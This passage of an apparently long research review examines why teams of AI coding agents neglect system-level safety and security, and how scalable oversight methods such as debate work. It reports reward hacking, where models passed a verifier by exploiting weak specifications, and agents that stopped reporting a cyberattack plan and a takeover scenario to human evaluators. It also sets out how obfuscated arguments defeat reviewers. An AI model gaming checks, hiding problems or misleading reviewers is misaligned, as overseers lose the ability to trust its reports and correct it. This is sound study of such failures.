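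A group can also waste a resource when its members choose too similarly. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) had groups of nine agents choose between services with limited capacity. Each agent received a random number, which was either the same for the whole group or different for each member. Two models chose each service about as often overall under one arrangement as under the other, but groups completed more requests when their members' numbers differed. Judging the agents one at a time would not reveal this difference, because it depends on how their choices combine.

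### Problems that no agent treats as its own

Psychologists use the term "diffusion of responsibility" for people's tendency to do less about a problem when others could also act. In an experiment by John Darley and Bibb Latané, 85% of participants tried to help someone having a seizure when they thought nobody else could hear, but only 31% did when they believed four others could, according to tianpan.co's *The AI Bystander Effect* (2026).

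A victim isn't always worse off when each person is less likely to help. If five listeners each helped independently 31% of the time, the chance that at least one would help is 1 − 0.69⁵, or about 84%. Whether at least one agent acts is likewise what matters for a team of agents.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, examined this question with a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and missing a case is fatal. Under the instructions, the program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to at most $1,000. No program could do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis and the budget was enough to treat only 14.

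In one condition a single agent did the whole job, and in the other a manager divided it into eight modules and gave one to each of eight coders, who couldn't message one another. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The gap was 35 to 36 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 5 points or less for two weaker models. On a second task, building a news recommender that was supposed to limit misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. A model's capability therefore doesn't predict how much worse its teams will do.

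Because the two goals conflict, missing more patients also saved money. The researchers treat the single agent's choice as the standard because one agent makes the whole decision with all the information about the problem.

Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers were told to check the safety of the whole system. People who divide review among agents could run into the same problem. A group chat helped somewhat with two models. Naming one coder as safety lead, with permission to change any file, worked better, and so did having the manager publish a document of safety requirements. Neither was reliable alone. On the sepsis task, only the two together consistently brought teams into the single agent's range.

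To find out why, Srinivasan and colleagues had a model read the transcripts of each run and record whether any agent tested the complete program on real data, whether any noticed that it was harming patients, and whether any tried to fix it. Teams of Mythos Preview did all three less often than the single agent, even though any of a team's nine agents could have done so. The researchers then estimated how much of each arrangement's advantage over the ordinary team remained after accounting for these behaviors. The figures are percentage points of sepsis cases caught.

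| Arrangement | Advantage over the ordinary team | Advantage remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Lead and document | 31.8 | 12.0 |

The three behaviors account for 84% of the single agent's advantage, which fits diffusion of responsibility. But they account for almost none of the document's effect, and the researchers infer that the document made the coders more cautious within their own modules.

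This evidence is weaker than a direct experiment because runs in which an agent tried to fix the program may also have differed in other ways. The model that labeled the transcripts was also given each run's result. On the news recommender, the same behaviors consistently explained part of the gap for only one model, Opus 4.7. All the models in the study were versions of Claude.

### Training or organization

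These studies compare different arrangements of the same trained models, so the immediate cause of a gap is how the work was organized. But training may explain why a model reacts to a team the way it does.

Srinivasan and colleagues point out that models learn to follow instructions closely, which is sensible for an agent working alone but can make a coder in a team ignore faults outside its module. Khatua and colleagues guess instead that models learn to distrust claims they can't verify, and an agent can't verify what its partner says about a separate copy of the code. In Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026), the CooperBench researchers call for training that rewards coordination. No one has tested either explanation by changing the training.

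Changing how a team is organized can have large effects without any training. In the clinic simulation, Paliskara and colleagues told the agents to book urgent patients the same day and to act on information from other callers. Opus 5 teams' success rate rose from 71% to 95%, so the agents evidently had the ability to do the job. By comparison, the coordinator reached 84% without those instructions.

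People's failures in groups also suggest that organization matters. Khatua and colleagues say that adding people usually makes human teams more productive, but they don't report how pairs of people do on the tasks in their study. Training could still be a reason that agents fail in similar ways to people, since models learn from what people wrote.

*Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence on training. It compares versions of seven small models from before and after the later stages of training. Copies of each version played games in which cooperating benefits the group but leaves the individual worse off. In one game, a player can give up some of its own payoff to give two others a larger total benefit. When giving was most worthwhile, models trained only on next-token prediction gave 54% of the time. Versions trained on example answers gave 16% of the time,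 and versions with further training on preferences or rewards gave 12%.

Later training clearly changed how these models behave in groups, but most of the drop came from imitating example answers, before the models received any reward for passing a check. The 54% rate may not reflect a real preference for cooperation, since it hardly changed when the benefit of giving fell by more than half.

### Rewards for a joint result

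Developers can also reward a team for what it produces together. The simplest method gives every agent the same reward R, so an agent that contributes nothing to a success earns as much as the one that did all the work. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) instead estimates how the result would change without agent i's contribution:

credit for agent i = R(all agents) − R(all agents except i).

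If the team would have succeeded anyway, agent i's credit is zero.

*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) applied the simple method to a 120-billion-parameter model. One copy of the model acts as chief executive and can hire up to eight others. The copies share the same parameters, and training adjusts everything they write according to the team's total reward. A time limit makes parallel work worthwhile, because a team that gets more done before the deadline earns more reward.

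The trained model did better with up to eight hires than alone on 12 of 16 benchmarks, by an average of 3.6 points. Two models without this training did worse as teams on 12 of the 16. This fits the idea that models get better at what training rewards, though the researchers note that the other two may have been unfamiliar with the software that runs the teams. Much of the gain came from extra computation. When a single agent was made to write as much as the team, it recovered about four fifths of the gain on the 11 benchmarks in this comparison where the team had done better, but it took about three times as long.

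Teams of eight scored lower than a single agent on two of the three coding benchmarks, with 41.6% against 48.3% on one of them. So a joint reward did not remove the teams' disadvantage on the kind of work that CooperBench tests, even though the training included coding tasks.

Training changed how the agents worked together. The share of teams in which one agent reviewed another's work rose from 40% to 67%, and specialists offered or planned to help a teammate in about 60% of runs, up from 10%. This cooperation did not carry over to a game where everyone gains most if enough players take the same risk. The share who took it fell from 98% to 56%, and the agents' reasoning increasingly favored the guaranteed payoff.

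Training rewarded the team's results but not telling people about problems. In one test, other agents pressed the model to join a cyberattack. It never joined, but the share of runs in which an agent reported the plan to the human evaluators fell from 77% early in training to zero by the end. Reporting also nearly disappeared in a test about taking control from a human committee. In a third test, about a falsified safety report, reporting fell and then largely recovered. Zarov and colleagues suggest that the agents stopped reporting because training never rewarded it, but they haven't isolated the cause. They plan to reward reporting in future training, which would test this explanation.

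## Is the training signal the cause?

Most experiments so far compared the same trained models under different conditions, so they can't show what training caused. Researchers can separate the explanations by changing one thing at a time: what the reward covers, how much of the system the model sees, or what the instructions say. Longer tasks would test the effect of accumulated errors, and programmers with the same task, time and information would provide a human baseline.

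### Rewarding stronger contracts

*Re:Form* (2025) changed the reward while keeping the models and programs the same. Researchers at Shanghai AI Laboratory trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models to add contracts to Dafny programs. They first trained the models to imitate 3,000 examples, then used reinforcement learning on 4,500 more. One reward depended on whether the verifier accepted the result. Another added a bonus if the contract was at least as strong as a reference contract written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. To earn the bonus, a contract had to accept every input the reference accepted and guarantee at least as much about the output.

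| Model size | Training | Programs that pass the verifier | Contracts at least as strong as the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | Imitation only | 34% | 18% |
| 0.5 billion | Verifier reward | 93% | 21% |
| 0.5 billion | Verifier reward and strength bonus | 66% | 30% |
| 14 billion | Imitation only | 63% | 34% |
| 14 billion | Verifier reward | 93% | 37% |
| 14 billion | Verifier reward and strength bonus | 86% | 55% |

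A contract can pass the verifier even if it guarantees almost nothing. For a function that searches a grid for the letter p, a model trained with only the verifier reward wrote a contract guaranteeing that both coordinates of the answer are at least −1 and less than the size of the grid. A model trained with the bonus wrote one guaranteeing that the function either finds a p or correctly reports that there is none. The first contract might not include a guarantee that the next function in a chain needs.

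The hypothesis predicts this pattern. The verifier reward greatly improved performance on what the verifier checks but barely changed contract strength, which improved much more once it was rewarded. However, strength can be checked one program at a time against the reference contract, so the experiment compares rewarded properties with unrewarded ones rather than local properties with system-level ones.

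The researchers also tested the 14-billion-parameter model on 300 multi-function programs from DafnyCOMP, although the training programs typically had only one or two functions. It passed the verifier on 14.0% of them, compared with 8.3% after imitation alone. If a program had three functions that each succeeded independently, raising the success rate per function from 44% to 52% would produce about the same gain. The model may therefore have improved at single functions without learning anything specific to combining them.

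### When the check is too weak

In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Max Tan gave models the opposite task, writing Dafny code to meet a given specification. A seven-billion-parameter model's average reward on held-out tasks rose from 0.02 to 0.58, then fell to 0.54 while its reward on the training tasks rose from 0.60 to 0.75.

Tan read a sample of the outputs and found that the model was exploiting weak specifications. A task about packing cowbells required only that the answer not be negative, so the model wrote a program that returned 0. Another specification included a function that computed the right answer, so the model wrote a program that called it. The verifier correctly accepted both programs, but neither showed the skill Tan wanted to train.

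Tan then widened the pool to 2,334 tasks and removed those whose specifications were inaccurate or trivial or gave away the answer, which left 1,149. On these, the held-out reward peaked at 0.25 and ended at 0.10. A larger model that could read the verifier's error messages and make up to four attempts did better, solving 5% of the held-out tasks before training and 31% afterward.

Ordinary tests can have the same weakness. *The Verification Horizon* reports that an Alibaba model improved on a broad range of software tasks after developers filtered out training tasks whose instructions were unclear or didn't match their tests. A reward for a system-level property would also train models to satisfy whatever the check measures, which may be much less than its designers intended.

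### Rewards for security and maintainability

In *Beyond Passing Tests*, Kadam (2026) trained two of Google's Gemma 4 models to write code that passes its tests and triggers no warnings from static analyzers, which search code for suspicious patterns without running it. The table compares the trained models with the originals. Each model, trained or original, wrote four answers, and a program kept the one that did best on the available tests and the analyzers.

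| Measure | Gemma 4 31B, original | Gemma 4 31B, trained | Gemma 4 26B, original | Gemma 4 26B, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainability warnings per 1,000 lines | 19.2 | 12.9 | 20.7 | 14.0 |
| Answers with a security warning | 36% | 28% | 38% | 29% |
| Web backends that work and resist attacks | 40% | 38% | 37% | 39% |
| Long repository tasks solved | 16% | 14% | 10% | 10% |

Maintainability warnings fell by about a third, but the differences in the last two rows are small enough to be due to chance. Training improved what the analyzers measure without clearly making the running programs safer. The training was fairly light, at several hours to a few days per model. The results also don't rule out an improvement of a few percentage points in resistance to attacks.

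Kadam also reviewed 124 studies that trained models for code quality. Only 15 measured any quality other than the one they targeted, so this literature can't show whether rewarding one property helps or harms the others. Rewarding quality without correctness also has a known failure, in which a model can avoid every warning by writing empty code.

Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL*, used a broader check on MiMo-V2.6-Flash, a 310-billion-parameter model from Xiaomi. After the tests ran, a second model inspected the repository and ranked the attempts that passed. Its criteria included whether a change had side effects and whether it was consistent with the rest of the code, both system-level properties.

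Suppose four attempts add the refund feature to the invoice service. Two fail the tests, one passes by calling the existing tax function, and one passes with a copy of that function. If passing earns 1 and failing earns 0, the average reward is 0.5, so both successful attempts have an advantage of 0.5 and training reinforces them equally. If the grader instead gives the attempt that calls the existing function a weight of 1 and the copy a weight of 0.4, the method splits the same total advantage proportionally, giving them 0.71 and 0.29. Training now favors the design that fits the system, and the penalty for failed attempts stays the same.

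After 28 training steps, the model trained with the grader solved 62% of DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software tasks. A version trained on test results alone solved 50%. Another model compared the quality of solutions to 30 of the tasks. Among solutions that passed the tests, those from the model trained with the grader won about 70% of the comparisons. The clearest improvements were in precision, avoiding unnecessary changes and avoiding side effects.

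This is the most direct evidence here that rewarding system-level qualities improves them in a large coding model. But the judge used the same criteria as the grader, so both may miss the same problems. The version without the grader had also begun to deteriorate; eight steps earlier, it had solved 58.5% of the tasks. A more independent test would have other agents extend the code from both versions and count how often they fail.

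This kind of training can work with an imperfect grader. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, trained models on health, legal and financial questions, using other models as graders. The grader that agreed most with a strong reference model did not always produce the best model, although very weak graders sometimes did harm. If this also holds for software, developers could reward system-level properties that only a fallible judge can assess.

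### Regressions and speed

Some training already rewards models for keeping old features working, yet in Pan and colleagues' experiment about a quarter of the successful changes broke something. How the reward combines test results may be part of the reason. *CodeLift* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward for passing every test as the standard recipe. This reward doesn't distinguish between causing a single regression and failing to add the new feature, because the model loses the whole reward in both cases.

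Rewarding the share of tests passed creates a different problem, because many of the tests pass before the agent starts. If 98 of 100 tests check old features, an agent that changes nothing scores 0.98. Xu and colleagues therefore give more weight to tests that fewer attempts pass. A model can learn from a regression test only when some of its attempts fail it, so even training that includes such tests may provide little practice at avoiding regressions.

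How fast the code runs also helps test the hypothesis, because ordinary tests don't measure it. Kadam compared 13 current models and found that the ones that solved more programming-contest problems also wrote code with fewer maintainability warnings (correlation −0.96) and did better on a test of secure coding (0.95). But their code was hardly more efficient (0.22).

The result for speed fits the hypothesis, but the results for maintainability and security are harder to explain. Ordinary tests don't reward those properties either, yet both improved along with general ability. Companies may reward them in ways they haven't described, or the same skills may help with all three. Stronger models also did better on two benchmarks that explicitly ask an agent to make a repository faster, with correlations of 0.95 and 0.98, so they may be able to write fast code but not do so by default.

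### Changing what the model sees

Mothukuri and Parizi's models failed more often when given more context. They produced 8 failures in 96 pieces of code (8%) with only the task description, and 18 in 72 (25%) with the files the task required. If missing files had caused the failures, providing them should have reduced the failure rate.

This is weak evidence against the explanation, because context also changes what a model writes. Without the repository's files, a model tends to write self-contained code, which has no field names from other files to get wrong. Given the files, it connects its code to them and has more chances to make a mistake. If the code without context had one such connection per piece and the code with the required files had five, the failure rate per connection would have fallen from 8% to 5%. A fair test would require the same connections in every condition.

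An agent may also fail to open the files that matter even when it can access all of them. *A.S.E 2.0* (2026) has 145 tasks based on real vulnerabilities in 51 open-source projects, and experts marked the security-relevant code in each repository. Agents viewed the relevant safeguard in only 27% to 36% of runs. A larger context window would not help an agent that doesn't look for the safeguard. Its search habits could come from training on tests of functionality, but the study did not vary training.

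Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, kept the task the same and changed only the code around it. They removed code at the sites of known memory errors in C and C++ projects and asked agents to write it again. In one version of each project, similar code elsewhere contained a safety check, and in the other it was less secure. The agents' code was secure about 35 percentage points less often in the less secure versions.

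Context can therefore lead a model into mistakes as well as help it avoid them. If the other nine routes in the invoice service had no login check, an agent that read them would be more likely to leave the check out of the tenth. We would expect this if next-token prediction teaches models to continue the patterns they see.

When Sun and colleagues asked the agents to review their own vulnerable code, the agents identified the flaw 70% of the time, so many of these failures did not come from ignorance of the flaw. When asked to explain the code instead, the agents said 77% of the time that they had based their choice on similar code elsewhere. Warning them about the existing code reduced the copying but did not stop it.

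### Stating the requirement

*BaxBench* (2025) measures how often models write web backends that are both correct and secure. It combines 28 applications with 14 programming frameworks to make 392 tasks. A program has to pass functional tests and withstand a set of prepared attacks. According to Kadam, the attacks in the original study succeeded against around half of each model's correct programs. In Kadam's own tests in 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a correct and secure program on the first attempt in 59% of tasks.

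A general instruction did not improve this. Kadam gave models four attempts per task, with and without a prompt that named the qualities the code should have. Claude Opus 5.5 produced correct and secure programs for 55% of the tasks with the prompt and 60.5% without it. The three other models tested this way also scored lower with the prompt.

Specific instructions work better. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) compared three conditions on BaxBench: a prompt that didn't mention security, a prompt with reminders written to match the attacks, and a database that supplied relevant security requirements. For each condition, the table totals the results from three sets of 28 programs.

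| Security instructions | Correct, of 84 | Correct and secure, of 84 | Secure share of correct programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73 | 51 | 70% |
| Reminders matched to the attacks | 67 | 58 | 87% |
| Requirements from a database | 58 | 49 | 84% |

Stating the right requirements prevented many of the vulnerabilities, so unstated requirements explain a substantial part of the security gap. But fewer programs worked, and with the database, the number that were both correct and secure didn't increase. The matched reminders also require someone to know in advance which attacks will come.

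Models can supply some of the missing requirements themselves. *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (2026) has a model analyze a task's risks before writing the code. On BaxBench, this balanced security and functionality better than general security advice did, with a modest loss of correctness. Like the agents that recognized their own flaws, these models evidently have security knowledge that they don't apply by default.

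Larger tasks leave more to fix. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) gave six leading agents 450 tasks based on 150 vulnerabilities, with instructions that never mentioned security. The agents' code worked in 74% to 91% of tasks, but even the best agent, running Claude Fable 5, produced code that was both working and secure in only 25%. The agents almost never avoided weaknesses that depended on an unstated policy, such as who may delete a record.

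A human programmer would also have to guess at such a policy or ask about it. But unstated requirements can't explain every failure. According to Kadam, most of the working code that agents wrote in SusVibes, an earlier repository-level benchmark, was insecure even when the request included hints about the vulnerability.

### Accumulating errors

If an agent has probability e at each step of making an error it never corrects, the independence baseline for n steps is (1 − e)ⁿ. This falls to one half at about 0.69/e steps, which is about 69 steps if e is 1% and 138 if e is 0.5%. Halving the error rate doubles the length of task that the agent completes half the time, so small gains in accuracy can make models capable of much longer work.

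Agents already complete tasks with many steps. In Dong and colleagues' experiment, the model trained with the grader took an average of 112 turns on DeepSWE tasks and solved 62% of them. If a single bad turn ruined a task, the model would have needed to get about 99.6% of its turns right to solve that many. The real figure can be lower, because an agent can run tests and repair its mistakes.

Agents also solve far more of these tasks than they used to. Kadam reports that the best system had solved 97% of SWE-bench Verified by September 2026, though OpenAI had stopped using the benchmark because of growing evidence that its tasks had leaked into training data. On DeepSWE, whose tasks were private until July 2026, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon each solved 75% to 77% in a single run.

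If accumulated errors caused the security failures, larger pieces of code should be less secure. Wu and colleagues could test this because they turned each vulnerability into three tasks, which were to fill in functions, write whole files and rebuild a large part of the repository. The code the agent had to write averaged 155, 1,782 and 4,120 lines respectively. Agents produced working code less often on the larger tasks, as we would expect if errors accumulated, but their code did not become less secure.

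This is good evidence that task size is not the main cause of the security failures. The agents neglected security even when they had only a few functions to write, as we would expect if neither their instructions nor their training had required it. However, security was already poor on the smallest tasks, so it had less room to decline on larger ones.

Code structure does get worse as work continues. Kadam describes results from SlopCodeBench, in which 15 agents repeatedly extended their own programs and the structure deteriorated in 77% of the runs. Instructions about quality gave the programs a better start but didn't slow the deterioration, so stating the requirement once was not enough. Each extension may do a little damage that no test detects. If so, accumulated damage and missing checks would both contribute to the deterioration.

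### The human baseline

Human code does better in most direct comparisons. On SlopCodeBench, the agents' code was 2.3 times as verbose as code in 473 open-source Python repositories and scored twice as high on a measure of structural decay. Kadam also tested four models on EffiBench-X, which compares how fast generated programs and expert solutions run. The models scored 48% to 62% of the expert level, and the strongest, Claude Opus 5.5, scored lowest.

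*Synthesizing Executable Specifications to Improve AI Programming Agents* (Jain, 2026) reports a larger gap on GSO, a benchmark based on changes that experts made to speed up real software. Agents using older models reached a target based on the experts' speedups in fewer than 5% of tasks. Stronger models have since done better.

These comparisons also set a high standard for people. The experts knew that speed was the goal, and the open-source repositories did not solve the same tasks. An ordinary programmer told only to produce the right output might also write slow code.

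Comparisons of security can have the opposite bias. Wu and colleagues built their benchmark from vulnerabilities in real software, mostly public projects, where people have long written most of the code. The original programmers had failed in these same places, so the best agent's 25% doesn't show that models are worse than people. In an older study that Kadam cites, researchers gave GitHub's Copilot situations in which people had introduced vulnerabilities. Copilot repeated the flaw more often than it wrote the corrected code, but less consistently than a human developer would.

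The most closely matched comparisons of human and AI code are Patel and colleagues' tests of rewritten functions and METR's blind reviews. In both, the human versions did better on average. But established projects had already accepted the human code, so the comparisons exclude most of the bad code that people write.

### Which explanations survive

None of these experiments rewards a model for one repository-wide property and then measures another that the reward leaves out. Developers could do this by training two copies of a model on the same tasks, penalizing only one for breaking a project's access rules, and then measuring access control and ease of later change in the code each copy writes. If only access control improved, the training hypothesis would have strong support. If neither improved, the result would count against it, unless the check was too weak or the training too short.

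| Result | What it weakens | What it leaves standing |
|---|---|---|
| A bonus for stronger contracts made models write more of them | Limited context and unstated requirements as full explanations for weak contracts | The training signal, and accumulated errors in programs with several functions |
| Fewer analyzer warnings did not clearly make programs safer | The idea that rewarding any measure of quality improves the whole system | The training signal, for what the check actually measures |
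| A grader that read the repository improved the quality of passing code | Limited context as a full explanation, since both versions could read the repository | The training signal, pending a more independent measure of quality |
| More context did not reduce structural failures | Limited context, but only slightly | All the explanations |
| Insecure surrounding code made new code less secure | Accumulated errors and unstated requirements as full explanations, since the task was the same | Context, and habits learned from next-token prediction |
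| Matched security reminders prevented many vulnerabilities | Lack of ability, and human-like failure that instructions can't correct | Unstated requirements, and training as the reason models need reminding |
| Larger tasks were less likely to work but no less secure | Accumulated errors and limited context as the main causes of insecure code | Unstated requirements and the training signal |
| Human code was often better, but the comparisons were uneven | The claim that models and people fail equally | Shared human weaknesses as a partial cause |

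## Oversight by dividing a system among reviewers

The people responsible for a large system often can't read all of it. Scalable oversight is the study of how people can use AI to help them judge work that is too large or too hard to judge alone. Several proposals break one large judgment into many small ones. A reviewer who reads only one function can give it full attention, and a second reviewer can quickly check the verdict.

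Dividing a system among reviewers suits locally checkable properties. System-level properties are harder because the number of combinations of components grows much faster than the number of components. A system of n components has n(n − 1)/2 pairs and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 triples. Suppose the invoice service has grown to 100 components, and a reviewer needs ten minutes for each component, pair or triple.

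| What the reviewers inspect | Number | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Every component alone | 100 | 17 hours |
| Every pair | 4,950 | 825 hours |
| Every triple | 161,700 | 26,950 hours, or over 13 working years |

Reviewers who each read only one component can't check whether any two components work together. Suppose a system has 5,000 pairs of components, and its only fault is that one component returns cents while another expects euros. A reviewer who checks 100 pairs at random has a 2% chance of including the faulty one. Contracts and other certificates can narrow the search to components that exchange data directly, but components can also affect each other through a shared database or an overloaded server.

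### Factored cognition

The research organization Ought studied factored cognition, the most direct way of dividing a judgment. Ought's *Factored Cognition* defines it as breaking sophisticated reasoning into many small, mostly independent tasks. One person receives a question and has a few minutes to answer it or ask sub-questions. Each sub-question goes to someone else, who may divide it again, and each answer goes back to the person who asked. Developers could then train a model to imitate these short steps and run far larger trees of sub-questions than people could.

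For the invoice service, the first question might be whether it is safe to release. One sub-question could be whether every route that changes data requires a login, which splits into one question for each of the ten routes. The reviewer of the tenth route will find the missing check, but only because someone higher in the tree asked about logins. A reviewer asked only whether that route works would correctly answer yes.

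Ought (2020) tested whether people who each see one step of an argument can together judge the whole argument. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was very likely true or very likely false. The expert backed the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with short quotations. A second expert added quotations that undermined the argument. Each judge saw one step and estimated how likely it was to hold, and the argument passed only if every step passed.

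People who saw the claim without any argument did no better than chance. With the full arguments, which averaged 4.2 steps, the results depended heavily on how Ought combined the ratings. Under one rule, the judges accepted 9 of the 25 false claims and rejected 12 of the 24 true ones. Under another, which Ought chose after seeing the data, they accepted one false claim and rejected 14 true ones.

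In eight of the nine cases where a false claim passed, the judges overlooked missing evidence. One claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims mentioned the film's politics, the ban and the reviewer's excitement that the film was spreading. But the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history, not its politics. The second expert could respond only with quotations, and no quotation can show that something is absent. The tenth route has the same kind of fault, since none of its lines is wrong.

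False alarms also become a problem as the number of parts grows. Judges accepted 10 of 24 true claims, as we would expect if they passed each valid step about 81% of the time, independently. At that rate, a flawless system of 100 components would pass about one review in a billion. For it to pass 95% of the time, reviewers could raise a false alarm on only about 0.05% of components. Film reviews are much vaguer than code, so programmers would probably do better than 81%, but their false alarm rate would have to be hundreds of times lower than the judges'.

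### Debate

Debate adds an opponent that is supposed to find mistakes. In the version proposed in *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), two models each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A person decides which model gave the most useful true information. One model wins only if the other loses, so each gains by exposing the other's mistakes.

"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of two models debating where someone should go on vacation. One model answers Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A full comparison would also cover many other factors, such as beaches and weather. The judge follows only one line of argument, but if both models are strong, the outcome is evidence about all the arguments they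 could have made.

Suppose a builder claims that none of the 4,950 pairs in the invoice service conflict. A critic who knows about the conflict between cents and euros says which half of the pairs contains it. The builder defends that half, the critic divides it again, and after at most 13 rounds one pair is left. The judge spends ten minutes on that pair instead of 825 hours on all of them. The same process takes at most 18 rounds for the 161,700 triples.

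Irving and colleagues make this precise with an analogy from computer science. They replace the judge with a program H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the question q. With n statements, where n is odd, the first debater can win if

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … ∃xₙ₋₁ such that H(q, x₀, …, xₙ₋₁) = 1.

In words, there is an opening statement x₀ such that, whatever the opponent replies, there is a further statement, and so on, until the judge agrees. If n can grow polynomially with the size of the question, perfect debaters allow this judge to settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. A judge who only checks a proposed solution can settle the problems in NP, which most computer scientists believe is a much smaller class.

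*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how a debate about a large code change might go. The critic says that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The builder traces the function step by step, and the critic disputes one step, a call to an outside library. The builder cites the library's documentation. The critic answers that the production servers run a different version. The judge now only has to look up a version number, even though the fault is a mismatch between the code and the servers.

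Irving and colleagues base their case for debate on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, and they say that only experiments can show where this holds. In their small experiment, two agents argued about a handwritten digit by revealing pixels to a classifier that had to name the digit. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. The agents could see the whole image, but a critic of a large program may know that something is wrong without knowing where.

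### Flaws that nobody can locate

Suppose the invoice service loses a few records every week, and the critic is sure that some pair of components conflicts but can't tell which. The critic must guess which half to dispute in each round, so the debate will end at the faulty pair about once in 5,000 attempts. Otherwise, the judge inspects a sound pair and sides with the builder.

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described debates in which people argued about physics questions before human judges. A dishonest debater could often make an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find, even when both debaters knew the conclusion was false. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

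They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two primes. A quick test shows that it is not prime, but nobody knows how to find its factors in a reasonable time. A dishonest debater claims that the number is prime and offers two steps: it has no factor below some number X, and none above X. At least one step must be false. An opponent who could reliably identify a false step for any X could use the answers to factor the number.

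A debater can build such an argument without knowing where its flaw is. The debater supports the answer by asserting a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong, then repeats this many times. A wrong answer then rests on many plausible subclaims, some of them false. A coding agent could do something similar without dishonest intent, by making a plausible guess about each component its code depends on.

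The judge can't reject all long arguments, because honest ones can also be long and depend on every step. Checking a few steps rarely distinguishes an honest argument from an obfuscated one, because almost all the steps in the obfuscated argument are correct too. If one step in 100 is wrong, a judge who checks ten at random has a 10% chance of finding it. Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust an argument only when a random search would probably expose a flaw. The argument must therefore be either short enough for such a search to work or robust enough that a few errors wouldn't overturn it.

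The PSPACE result doesn't help here because it assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives protocols in which the honest side needs only a polynomial number of steps, even against an opponent that uses exponentially many. But the debaters must write out the complete argument in a form that a person could judge. For software, the builder would have to document why every piece works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance.

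### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues' 2025 protocol avoids this requirement. Its critic, called the estimator, only has to give the probability that each part is wrong, rather than find the flaw. The other side is called the prover.

1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives a probability that the claim under debate is true.
2. The prover says whether this probability is too high, too low or about right, and divides the claim into a few subclaims.
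3. The estimator assigns a probability to every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. A program works out what these probabilities imply for the original claim. If they contradict the estimator's first answer in the direction the prover predicted, the prover gains points. If they differ in the other direction, the prover loses points.
5. The prover picks one subclaim, and the process repeats.
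6. In the last round, a person judges the small claim that remains, and this verdict takes the place of the estimator's new probabilities.

If the estimator gives a claim a 90% chance and then gives its subclaims probabilities that imply 60%, a prover who said the first estimate was too high gains 0.3 on average, multiplied by a weight that grows each round. An estimator who misjudges a claim must therefore either correct the estimate later and lose points for the contradiction, or face the human judge.

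Obfuscation no longer helps the prover. Suppose that exactly one of the 100 components is faulty and neither side can tell which. The estimator can give each component a 99% chance of being sound and the whole system a 0% chance. To do this, it must be able to give probabilities for combinations of components, because if the 100 risks were independent, the system would have a 37% chance of being sound. When the prover picks a component, the judge almost certainly finds it sound, and the prover gains only 0.01 because the estimate was already 99%.

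But the estimator could use the same tactic against a correct system by casting a little doubt on every part. An honest prover can overcome this only if small doubts about the parts don't add up to a large doubt about the whole. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this condition ρ-stability. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ·ε chance of changing. Suppose the claim is that most studies of a drug find that it works, and two thirds of them do. Many studies would have to be flawed to overturn this claim, so ρ is only 4.

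The claim "Every route requires a login" is much less stable. Suppose one of the ten routes doesn't require a login, and each is equally likely to be that route. Each subclaim then has a 10% chance of being wrong, but the conclusion is certainly wrong, so ρ is 10, the number of routes. The same is true of any claim that holds only if all its parts do.

This limits how much the protocol can reduce checking. The number of debates needed before training gets a useful signal grows like ρᵈ, where d is the number of rounds. If 100 components form ten groups of ten, two rounds narrow the debate to a single component. The formula then gives 16 debates for ρ = 4 and 100 for ρ = 10, as many as there are components. For an invariant that a single bad component can break, the protocol is therefore no quicker than checking every component. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that a builder provide many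 overlapping tests, so that the case for the code does not depend on any one of them.

They prove two bounds on the prover's average payoff. An honest prover with a stable argument, who can answer every subquestion, earns at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on nearly all questions, whatever the estimator does. And for every prover there is an estimator, with somewhat more computing power, who holds the prover to at most

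P(the prover's answer is correct)/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η,

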